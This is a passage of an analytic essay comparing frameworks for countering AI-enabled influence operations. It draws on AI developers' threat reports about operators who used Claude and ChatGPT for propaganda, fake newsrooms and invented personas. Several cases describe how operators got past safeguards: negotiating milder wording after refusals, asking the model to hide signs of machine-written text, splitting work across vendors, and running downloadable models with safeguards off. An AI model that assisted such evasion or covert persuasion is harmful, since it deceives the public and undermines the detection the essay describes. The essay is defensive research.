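# Security, Content Moderation and Public Health as Frameworks for Countering AI-Enabled Influence Operations

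## The three frameworks and how to compare them

An influence operation is an organized attempt to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. States and political parties run such operations, as do firms that sell the service to clients. Efforts to stop them take three broad forms. Intelligence services and foreign ministries treat an operation as a hostile act and investigate who committed it. Social media companies treat it as a breach of their rules and remove the accounts. Health agencies and some psychologists treat it as an exposure, like contaminated water, and try to protect the people who come into contact with it. AI has made operations cheaper to run, and it has also given the companies whose models the operators use a new role in the defense.

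Concealment separates an influence operation from sincere error and open propaganda. Pamment (2020), in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation*, defines misinformation as verifiably false content that people share without intending to mislead or harm anyone. A father who wrongly believes that a vaccine causes infertility and warns his friends is spreading misinformation. Pamment objects to calling this a "campaign", since people who don't intend to mislead aren't coordinating either. Disinformation is also false, but the people spreading it intend to deceive or profit. An influence operation doesn't have to include false statements, because its operators can leak a real email in the week before a vote or present a true event without its context.

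In August 2019, Twitter stopped selling advertising to state-controlled media but let those outlets keep their ordinary accounts, after investigators disclosed that Chinese state-controlled media had paid to promote criticism of the Hong Kong protests on the platform. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, expected Twitter to have trouble telling which outlets a state controls, and pointed to Baltnews, a network that the Kremlin ran while presenting it as independent. Baltnews fits the definition of an influence operation because it hid its owner, while open propaganda from a broadcaster that admits who owns it does not. Many cases mix open and covert activity, as when an embassy openly shares a story that its own fake accounts planted, so *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* counts any effort that relies "in part or in whole" on covert activity.

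### What AI changes

Staffing used to limit the size of an influence operation, because people had to write the posts in the right language and remember what each invented person had said. Language models now do much of this work, in bulk and in languages the operator cannot speak. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, using Anthropic's model Claude to produce large numbers of articles. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Invented people have also become easier to sustain. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that worked through invented journalists and a think tank that was a front.

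Agents, AI programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own, can now run the whole workflow. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, report that Iran, China and groups in Israel deployed hundreds of agents on platforms such as Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened the fake accounts, filled them with false political posts and coordinated the messaging. The campaigns were crude, but they ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, mostly with the safeguards off. This is probably the more lasting problem for defenders, because an operator who runs a model on his own computers leaves AI developers no records to investigate.

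Chatbots can also spread false stories. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* treats the episode as a warning, because people may trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post. Experiments have shown that AI can write persuasive text, but DiResta considers it an open question whether all this extra output moves public opinion.

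### Who acts, and on what evidence

| | Security | Content moderation | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Intelligence services, foreign ministries, police, companies' threat intelligence teams | Social media companies | Health agencies, researchers, doctors |
| What they look for | The operator and its sponsor | Accounts that deceive others or break other rules | Who has met a claim, and why it takes hold |
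| What counts as evidence | Shared servers, payments, intercepted messages, with a stated level of confidence | Sign-up records, device traces, posting patterns, the posts themselves | Surveys, trials, rates compared between groups |
| What they do | Name the operator, impose sanctions, prosecute, warn other targets | Remove, demote or label | Answer questions, warn in advance, teach |
| Under what law | Intelligence, criminal and sanctions law | The company's terms of service and, in the EU, the Digital Services Act | Public health mandates, research ethics, data protection law |

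Threat intelligence, in the first column, is evidence about an adversary's identity, methods and infrastructure that defenders can act on and share. AI developers belong in two columns because their teams investigate as an intelligence service does and then ban the accounts, as a platform does.

The legal basis determines what each party can do. In the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from ordering the removal of most lawful speech, including false speech, while a company may delete such speech under terms its users accepted. A health agency can say that a claim is wrong but usually has no power over the person who made it. Pamment considers a significant EU law against misinformation unlikely and undesirable, because people have a right to express false views. He finds the free-speech defense weaker for disinformation, which involves malign intent, but notes that little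 EU case law treats spreading it as a breach of fundamental rights.

François separates manipulative actors (A), deceptive behavior (B) and harmful content (C), which helps explain why the three groups so often misunderstand each other. In 2019 she observed that the American public was arguing mostly about actors, technology companies were policing behavior, and governments were most concerned with content. Pamment's version for the EU adds degree (D), meaning how far the material travels and to whom, and effect (E), meaning the harm it does, for example to an election or to people's health.

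Security work begins with actors (A). Public health work begins with the extent of people's exposure (D) and moves on to effects (E). Content moderation is harder to place. François files it under content (C), which is right for threats or false cancer cures, but companies deal with covert networks by starting from behavior (B). When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it had acted on their behavior, not on what they posted. Later analysis also found hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs in the network.

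The starting letter tends to determine what people call a case, and therefore who is responsible for it. In Pamment's scheme, signs of a state or its proxies (A) indicate foreign interference, while hidden coordination and inauthentic behavior (B) on a scale that implies organization (D) indicate an influence operation. He proposes that the EU's diplomatic service lead on both, and that the European Commission's departments for justice, technology, communication and education handle misinformation.

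An operation's actor, behavior and content also come to light at different speeds. On September 11, 2014, Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, supported by videos and a website. Officials soon recognized a hoax (C). Investigators later established that the accounts had worked together to fake a local panic (B). The platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm the actor (A), the Internet Research Agency, a company in Saint Petersburg that ran fake accounts.

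### Fifty newspapers that do not exist

Suppose fifty AI-written websites appear, styled as small-town newspapers in one American state. Most articles are accurate reports of weather, road closures and school sports. Once a week, each site runs a version of the same false story, which claims that a chemical in the tap water is making children ill and that officials know it. Fake local accounts post the links. A contractor runs the sites and the fake accounts for a foreign government. One real person, a retired teacher with a blog, believes the story and reposts it every day.

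An intelligence analyst wants to know who is behind the sites. She looks up who registered the domains, finds that forty of the sites share a server and an advertising account, and matches the server to one from an earlier operation. Under Pamment's rubric, she would list each proposition with its source and likelihood, and keep her overall judgment separate from the evidence. After some months she attributes the sites to the contractor and, with less confidence, to a foreign ministry. Her service gives the platforms the domain and account names as indicators, the technical traces that let another defender find the same operation, and the government imposes sanctions. She never needs to know whether the chemical is harmful. If the contractor had been working for a candidate for governor, her agency would probably have lacked the authority to continue, and the sites would have stayed up.

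A platform investigator starts from the accounts that post the links. Three hundred of them signed up in batches from a handful of devices, and they post within seconds of one another under the names of people who don't exist. He can remove them within days on that evidence, whoever is paying. He can also block links to the sites on his platform, but the sites are on someone else's servers and the operator can move them. The retired teacher is a harder case because she posts the same links as often as the fake accounts do, so a detection rule tuned to posting patterns will catch her too.

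An epidemiologist begins with the readers. Her specialty, infodemiology, is the study of how information spreads through a population and what determines its spread. *Are We Sure We Fully Understand What an Infodemic Is?* recounts that Gunther Eysenbach modeled it on epidemiology. She surveys households in counties where many people read the sites and in similar counties where few do. If 12 percent of households in the first group have given up tap water, against 5 percent in the second, she estimates the effect at seven percentage points. That estimate depends on the two groups being otherwise alike, since people who already distrust the water board are more likely to read such a story. She also learns that residents had been asking for a year why the water tasted different, and that nobody had answered. *Measuring the Burden of Infodemics* calls such unanswered questions information voids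 and counts them among the things that let misinformation grow. So she persuades the water board to publish its test results and asks local doctors to explain them. She treats the retired teacher as a resident with a reasonable question, and she does not investigate the foreign ministry.

The investigator might close his case in a week, with the analyst still months from a name and sales of bottled water still rising.

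### Virus, weapon, pollution

Each framework relies on a metaphor. Security officials speak of weapons, health officials of viruses, and people who want platforms to clean up false content speak of pollution. *Combating contamination and contagion* argues that such metaphors shape the questions researchers ask and even the methods they choose. In *The complexity of misinformation extends beyond virus and warfare analogies*, Frischlich, Olsson and colleagues (2025) accept that "infodemic" and "information warfare" are useful shortcuts, but object that these analogies hide the system through which misinformation travels, and with it some of the solutions. Yale Scientific's *The Complexity Chasm* lists the system's four levels as individuals, social groups, social media, and states and societies. In the case of the fifty newspapers, considering all four levels draws attention to, for example,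 the parents' groups that passed the story around, which someone thinking about infected individuals or enemy governments could easily overlook.

The pollution comparison has led to the most literal policy proposal. *Misinformation as Information Pollution* (2023) proposes a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes polluters pay for the harm they do to others. But the comparison assumes that the content itself is harmful. *COVID-19 Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks* (2020) points out that much effective disinformation is neither false nor directly harmful in itself, so moderators who block by content will miss it unless they block much more broadly. For example, nearly everything on the fifty sites would pass a fact-check.

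*The virus metaphor for misinformation is flawed*, published in The Skeptic, accepts that epidemic models can usefully describe how misinformation spreads, but denies that a similar curve of spread proves a similar vulnerability or that a "vaccine" must follow. The psychologist Sander van der Linden defends both the comparison and the models in *Comparing misinformation to a virus is both accurate and useful*. *Fake news, real war* (2025) objects on different grounds, arguing that treating misinformation as a mental failing of those who believe it blames the targets, when deliberate campaigns are acts of aggression by one group against another.

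That complaint about the public health framework is fair, but the security framework also has a drawback, because someone must decide who the enemy is. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the United States was interested in acquiring machine-learning tools for overseas propaganda campaigns, which American analysts would not classify as a threat. Analysts using the security framework also tend to overlook domestic operators, although *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) judged domestic disinformation far more prolific and influential in democracies than foreign operations.

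The word "infodemic" shows how easily two of these comparisons merge. The World Health Organization uses it for an excess of information, true and false, during a health emergency. In *Rethinking the Infodemic*, Rychnovská finds two security framings in the policies that grew up around the term, information as a disease and information as a weapon. Under the disease framing, a vaccine skeptic is someone to listen to and reassure, while under the weapon framing the same person is a possible instrument of a hostile state. An official who uses both framings can go from caring for that person to suspecting them without changing vocabulary.

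### Measuring spread

Outsiders seldom know what an operation was meant to achieve, so its success is hard to judge. In *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020), Ben Nimmo, a researcher who tracks these campaigns, proposed sorting operations into six categories by their spread rather than by their success. Anyone can assign a category from public evidence as soon as the posts appear.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | The water story at that point |
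|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | One Facebook group for parents |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Parents', anglers' and church groups, all on Facebook |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The same groups, plus X and TikTok |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A regional television station runs the story |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for governor repeats it |
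| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | The state suspends water treatment |

OpenAI placed the two operations it reported in October 2026 at four and five on the scale. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company had never before reported campaigns it considered high-impact. Oddly, a call for violence puts an operation in Category Six even if only a dozen people read it. A larger limitation is that the categories track how far an operation spreads, not whether people believe it, though this hardly matters to some operators. The introduction to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview with two Clemson University researchers, observes that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead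 try to influence what they talk about. For that purpose, getting on the evening news is already a success.

The scale is worse at measuring operations that use AI personas to befriend people. A persona that spends six months winning the trust of thirty parents would stay in Category One. In April 2025 Anthropic described a firm that ran such personas for paying clients, and said the field needed new ways to assess operations that rely on building relationships and joining communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes measuring individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and the information that models hold.

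### Detection, accountability and civil liberties

Three tests make it possible to compare cases as different as a sanctions file and a vaccine-advice trial. Detection covers the share of operations that defenders find, how early they find them, and how often they accuse the innocent. The share is the hardest to establish because nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed. Epidemiologists have the same problem with unreported disease, and sometimes estimate the total by comparing two independent counts. Suppose the analyst finds 40 of the fake newspapers, a university team finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The university team has found 60 percent of the analyst's 40. If it finds 60 percent of all such sites, the total is 30 divided by 0.6, or 50. The method requires the two counts to be independent, and few real investigations meet that condition. If the teams have been sharing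 indicators, their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low.

Earliness is simpler to record because it only requires noting the Breakout category on the day of discovery. The share of flagged accounts that are false alarms depends heavily on how rare fake accounts are. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of them fake, and its detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of genuine users. It would catch 9,000 fakes but also flag 49,950 real people, so about 85 percent of the flagged accounts would be genuine. This is why companies look for several signs at once, and why a human should check before anyone removes an account.

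Accountability concerns who can check the evidence and who answers for mistakes. An intelligence service may have to keep its sources secret. A platform holds logs that no outsider sees, and François calls the resulting gap in knowledge "immense". Some platforms' terms also forbid the data collection outside researchers need. Partly for this reason, the Carnegie Endowment could not say how well takedowns work. It had only fragments of evidence, such as unverified company statements, draft studies and US intelligence. Pamment advised the EU's own monitoring teams to state their methods openly and accept scrutiny.

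The civil liberties test concerns whose lawful speech or private data a countermeasure affects, and what remedy those people have. The Carnegie Endowment considers removing fake accounts more or less politically neutral, while emotional counter-messaging can be hard to tell from political advocacy. Measures that look neutral can still hurt bystanders. François warns against banning anonymous accounts, because they protect vulnerable speakers and a ban would barely slow a well-funded intelligence service. Data collection affects more people than removal does, since investigators read genuine users' logs to find the fake ones, and health surveys record the opinions of people nobody suspects. François would ask a platform how it notifies the people affected, including those who joined in good faith, and whether they can appeal. The retired teacher needs to know which rule she broke, and she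 needs someone at the company to read her reply.

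## Threat reports from AI developers

A company that runs an AI model for customers can see what an operator types into it, sometimes while the campaign is still being planned. Since early 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the operations it finds, and Anthropic has done the same since 2025. In a typical report, the company describes the operators, what they used the model for and how far the material spread, and announces that it has banned their accounts. Much of the evidence consists of private conversations between a customer and a chatbot.

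### From a prompt to a ban

Operators tend to reveal themselves through the tasks they request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Kenyan operator who had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Anthropic trains automated systems to detect such tasks. Account data also helps identify operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China and mostly kept mainland office hours. Some operators even name their employer. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so Iranian propagandists signed up with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, but then repeatedly told Claude which institution they worked for.

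Other investigations start with a tip. Meta tipped off OpenAI about a user, probably in Russia, who wrote pro-Russian commentary for African news sites. Many of the articles carried the byline of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, and the tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator.

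Investigators then search the open internet for text that the model wrote. A user with links to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts, none of which declared any connection to Rybar. Matches like these link public accounts to a private prompt, and in this case they also provided a rough experiment on reach. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since one prompt had produced both tweets, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. It could not establish how the text got from the ChatGPT user to the six accounts.

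After the ban, the company shares its indicators. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes one such exchange. Microsoft had exposed several websites run by Iranian operators, OpenAI found and banned ChatGPT accounts that were writing for them, and Meta used OpenAI's information to confirm that an Instagram account had an Iranian connection. The EU has promoted shared formats for recording indicators because they speed up these exchanges.

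### Before launch and after

A social media company usually first sees an operation when its posts are already circulating. An AI developer may see the target list and invented biographies earlier, because operators now ask models to draft them. The developer loses this advantage once the operator copies the text out. Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation that has gone live, and then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

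Developers can have trouble reporting what happened to content after it left their platforms. An operator whom Anthropic connects to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to ghost-write testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In its list of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

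A ban also doesn't affect material the user has already generated. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to invent stories in favor of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. A second script scheduled the videos on YouTube a month ahead. If nobody had warned YouTube, the channel could have kept publishing for weeks after Anthropic closed the last account.

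Anthropic's September report has nine influence cases.

| Operation | What started the investigation | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from an outside research project | Four |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | Anthropic's investigations in the region | Two |
| Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia | Anthropic's own detections | Two |
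| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Anthropic's own detections | None given |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Anthropic's own investigations | Three |
| Invented news for Awami League supporters in Bangladesh | Anthropic's own investigations | Three |
| Media workers tied to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Anthropic's own investigations | Two |
| Political tweets in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | One |
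| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, tied to UAE officials | Anthropic's own investigations | Three |

Anthropic found seven of the nine operations by itself, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from that. The company says it picked "the most notable and novel" activity and that these cases are not typical. Readers cannot tell how many operations it caught and left out, and no one can count those it missed. This selection also makes the geography hard to interpret. None of the nine operations originated in the United States, perhaps because American operators use other tools or stay within the rules, or because Anthropic found some and judged them less interesting. The UAE's inclusion is some evidence against the suspicion that the company only exposes Washington's adversaries, since the UAE is a close American partner. OpenAI has a clearer conflict of interest in its June 2026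 report on Chinese campaigns against data centers, because it was itself a target.

The ratings deserve some caution too. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three although it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. It put the Malaysian platform in Category Two, although that platform also worked across several sites without reaching genuine communities. By the scale's definitions, both probably belong in Category Two.

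### Seventy newsrooms and one advertising agency

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 news sites that posed as independent local newsrooms for readers on six continents. It registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and served every site from a single software installation, which is how investigators connected them.

Each prompt required Claude to return an article in the same machine-readable structure, with web formatting, an exact length and three or four links to other articles on the site. A program could then publish the article without an editor, and the links helped the site rank higher in search results. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

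Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. Anthropic found that the operators rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated regions without the original context. The articles carried the bylines of invented reporters. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, posted comments. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for each region.

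It is less clear who paid for the network. It supported different sides in different countries, which fits an agency working for clients, and Anthropic suspects that one or more of them had a stake in the Congo-Rwanda conflict. It cites 318 articles on the Congo that mostly took the government's side, but these made up under 4 percent of the output, so the count alone is weak evidence. The followers are better evidence, because most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to the Congo. Anthropic says it cannot confirm who the clients were and found no sign that a government directed the network. The attribution therefore identifies the contractor but not its clients, whose identities an influence-for-hire business would want to hide.

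Anthropic says it stopped the network early. That is accurate in terms of audience size, since most articles drew little visible engagement and the operation stayed in Category Two. But most of the commenting accounts date from June and July 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so the network had at least four months to work.

The case does fairly well on accountability. Anthropic published the deployment identifier and a sample of the domains, so a hosting company or a rival researcher can confirm that the sites belong together. It is harder for outsiders to verify the link between the operator's Claude account and a named French company, which presumably rests on customer records. The harm to civil liberties looks small, since the reporters did not exist and the agency lost only its account with one AI company.

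### A radio station in Bangui

Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic in 2017, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to write the station's daily material with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and told the model to remove stylistic signs of machine-written text. The operators also offered places in a Russian training program for journalists in exchange for airtime for the same material on the national broadcaster.

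The operator also used Claude to manage the staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and it scored employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. According to Anthropic, Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, but the operator kept the weighting under a neutral name. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead.

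This is the only one of the nine cases that Anthropic rated Category Four, and Anthropic learned of it from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner and INPACT, not through its own detection. The researchers independently confirmed the identities of the people involved, so the attribution to an influence branch of Wagner's successor organization known as Politology is more solid than one based on chat logs alone. The high rating has little to do with AI, since the radio station had an audience years before the operator opened a Claude account and can still broadcast with that account closed.

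The operators also forged gendarmerie and defense ministry documents and kept updated files on opposition politicians. Reading the operators' prompts intruded on their privacy, but it revealed their more serious intrusion on the politicians' privacy.

### False fronts

Two of OpenAI's later 2026 reports involve institutions that looked real from outside. In one, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, investigators followed AI-generated social media posts to the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong names. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor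 of food science. A report on Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" in the name of Germany's traffic-light coalition.

Outsiders could and did check much of this. Susan Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that she had no association with it (*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that at least three current and former Council experts appeared on the site and that none had heard of the institute.

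The institute rejected the charge and attacked the weakest point in OpenAI's case, arguing that third parties citing its work or using its name does not prove coordination or common funding. ChatGPT had not written the articles on the website. The evidence tying the institute to Russia is partly the translation errors and partly a set of accounts whose users prompted in Russian and hid behind VPNs, and only OpenAI can inspect those accounts. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, and was fair to them in saying that it could not determine how they were related to the Russian operators. The company put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

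The October report describes a more successful front. It was built around an invented person, Mia Clark, who supposedly headed a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that people in Latin America did research for the center in good faith, apparently without knowing that Russians controlled it. They produced much of its published work, so an AI-text detector would not have flagged most of it.

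OpenAI learned of the wider operation largely because the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The operators had reason to exaggerate their success in these reports, and OpenAI found them taking credit for events they had not caused. It therefore looked for public evidence of the operation. Johnson describes a fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May, in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

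The Category Five rating followed a longer chain of events. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring Bandera's admirers from entry. This is narrative laundering, in which operators plant an invented story and pass it through seemingly independent sources until real people repeat it.

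The Iranian operation in the same report, rated Category Four, used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its social media comments attracted little notice, but one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. An AI developer may see signs of an operation before launch, but the articles that OpenAI identified in this case ran for about fifteen months, from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of the report.

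OpenAI did not name the outlets, according to Antoniuk, so reporters had to find them. NPR reports that NBC counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors at the Middle East Monitor, a British site that has since removed the author pages. Leaving out the names spared editors some embarrassment but kept readers from learning which articles to distrust.

In May 2024, by contrast, none of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* scored above Category Two. OpenAI was more struck by how closely the 2026 operations resembled those from before AI than by any gain in effectiveness from better models. Its investigators found that placing stories in established outlets reached more people than running fake accounts. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut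 and that it helped get them caught, while the Iranians gained English good enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

### A rating that came down

Stop News, a Russian operation that ran imitation news outlets for Africa and Britain, shows how outside researchers can help correct a developer's assessment. OpenAI exposed the operation in October 2024 and rated it Category Three, largely because several British websites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later examined those websites and found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two and explained why in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

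VIGINUM could make that correction because the websites were public, but no outsider could have corrected a mistake about what a user typed. OpenAI prints some redacted excerpts from chats, and in its February scam cases it warns that the main evidence is the scammers' own input, which it cannot verify. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the Malaysian platform, whose dashboards recorded millions of views for one official's account. These caveats are honest, but each company also chose which evidence to publish, so readers have to trust its investigators to judge whether an operator was boasting, joking or writing fiction.

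The Stop News operators had also come back after the first ban. They opened new accounts, made far fewer images with OpenAI's tools and turned to short videos with an AI-generated newsreader. VIGINUM reported that the operation's use of AI images had dropped sharply after Meta and OpenAI published their findings, so exposure hindered the operation somewhat but did not stop it. OpenAI could see that the operators used ChatGPT to write scripts and prompts for the videos, but it could not tell whose software had produced the videos.

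### Everyone else's prompts

To find one operator, a company has to scan the prompts of all its customers, including honest ones. Automated systems do the first pass, so presumably no employee reads most conversations. But people confide in chatbots, and investigators see what they say. OpenAI identified some users as workers in Cambodian scam centers partly because they had asked for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer".

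The logs also hold information about people who never signed up for the service. In the MEK case, operators had Claude copy the writing style of a real activist from some 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then used Claude to chat with his contacts inside Iran. They analyzed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people, and sorted other Iranians by city, political alignment and arrest record. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know that an AI-assisted impostor was writing to them. Without monitoring, the operation might never have been discovered, but the monitoring also left an American company holding material that could send those people to prison if it leaked. Anthropic reports that it banned the accounts but does not mention any attempt to warn the contacts, which may have been impossible to do safely.

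Detection also puts ordinary political work at risk. Speechwriters and campaign volunteers write words for other people to say, and a request for 50 supportive tweets about an electricity tariff isn't deceptive in itself. The deception begins when fake accounts post the tweets, which the AI developer can't see. The Kenyan operator stated the intention in the prompt, but others won't. A detector trained on such cases will also flag marketing staff, or a researcher who makes sample propaganda for an experiment. The Kenyan operator also used the same template for retail brands.

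In the United States, constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, not to a company enforcing its own terms. This matters because Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" but does not define the phrase in its report, so customers cannot know beforehand which prompts might reach the police, or in which country. Publishing the threshold for sharing and the yearly number of referrals would give little help to people running influence operations.

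The reports also contain little about remedies. Anthropic's September report does not cover how a banned user can appeal, how many have tried or whether any succeeded. For an appeal to be effective, the company would need to tell the user roughly which conduct broke the rules, but it has a reason to be vague, because a precise answer teaches a real operator what to avoid. A reviewer outside the investigating team could read the full log and give the user a short reason. An organization named in a report has more at stake than a lost account. The Burke Institute could answer in the press, but it had no neutral body to hear the dispute.

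### Operators who use something else

A developer's ban covers only its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company increasingly finds operators using several models. The operator behind the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write some 1,500 image prompts, probably for other companies' models, since Claude did not generate images. Each developer sees only part of such an operation, so an operator who spreads the work across enough models may never be detected.

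Refusals have the same limit. The Turkish firm in the Malaysian case met several, including one after Claude identified a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, but it negotiated milder wording and continued its work. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterward became Japan's prime minister. The plan was to include fake emails from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

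OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to the user's reports, the wider effort involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, and the operators ran open-weight (downloadable) Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. OpenAI found the hashtag from the status report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, where it had little effect. The most popular meme it found on Pixiv had 108 views, and no version of a video on YouTube had more than four.

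OpenAI uncovered a large Chinese program because one of the operators asked its model for help with paperwork, although they had not used the model for the posts it found. Detection by AI developers therefore tends to catch careless operators and those who think American models are worth the trouble of using a VPN. An operator who uses only local models escapes it altogether, as the users of the autonomous agents that Frenkel and colleagues described mostly could. If the Chinese user had polished the status report with Qwen, OpenAI would have had only a refused request from mid-October and no reason to think that anyone had carried out the plan.

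## The European Union's system for foreign information manipulation

The European Union handles foreign influence operations as part of its foreign and security policy. It has its own definition of the threat, a common format for recording incidents and, since October 2024, a sanctions list for the people it holds responsible. It can freeze these people's funds and refuse them entry. An AI developer can close an operator's account, but it has neither of these powers.

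### A definition built on conduct

The EU calls the threat foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), has worked on the problem since 2015 and publishes regular threat reports. The fourth, *Dismantling the FIMI House of Cards* (EEAS, 2026), defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behavior must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. States and private groups can commit it, directly or through proxies.

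The EU's definition of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) doesn't require content to be false. An analyst can therefore record that 300 accounts posted the same link within a minute without deciding whether the linked article is true. At least on paper, this keeps officials from ruling on political truth. But the definition is vague about harm. A potential effect on "values" is enough, so nobody has to show that any harm occurred. Courts also rarely test the label, because most FIMI breaks no law.

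The word "foreign" also matters because a citizen and a foreign news agency have different rights to mislead in public debate, as Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a joint report by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and its Ukrainian counterpart. A network's foreign origin is often the justification for investigating it, yet an analyst can establish that origin only by investigating. She has to start before she knows whether the network is within her remit, and some networks will turn out to be domestic.

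### Recording one incident

European analysts borrowed their working methods from cybersecurity, where defenders have long written up attacks in a standard form so that others can recognize them. For example, the fake newsrooms of LKM Company, the French advertising agency, published near-identical articles about the war between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. An analyst could record this in four steps.

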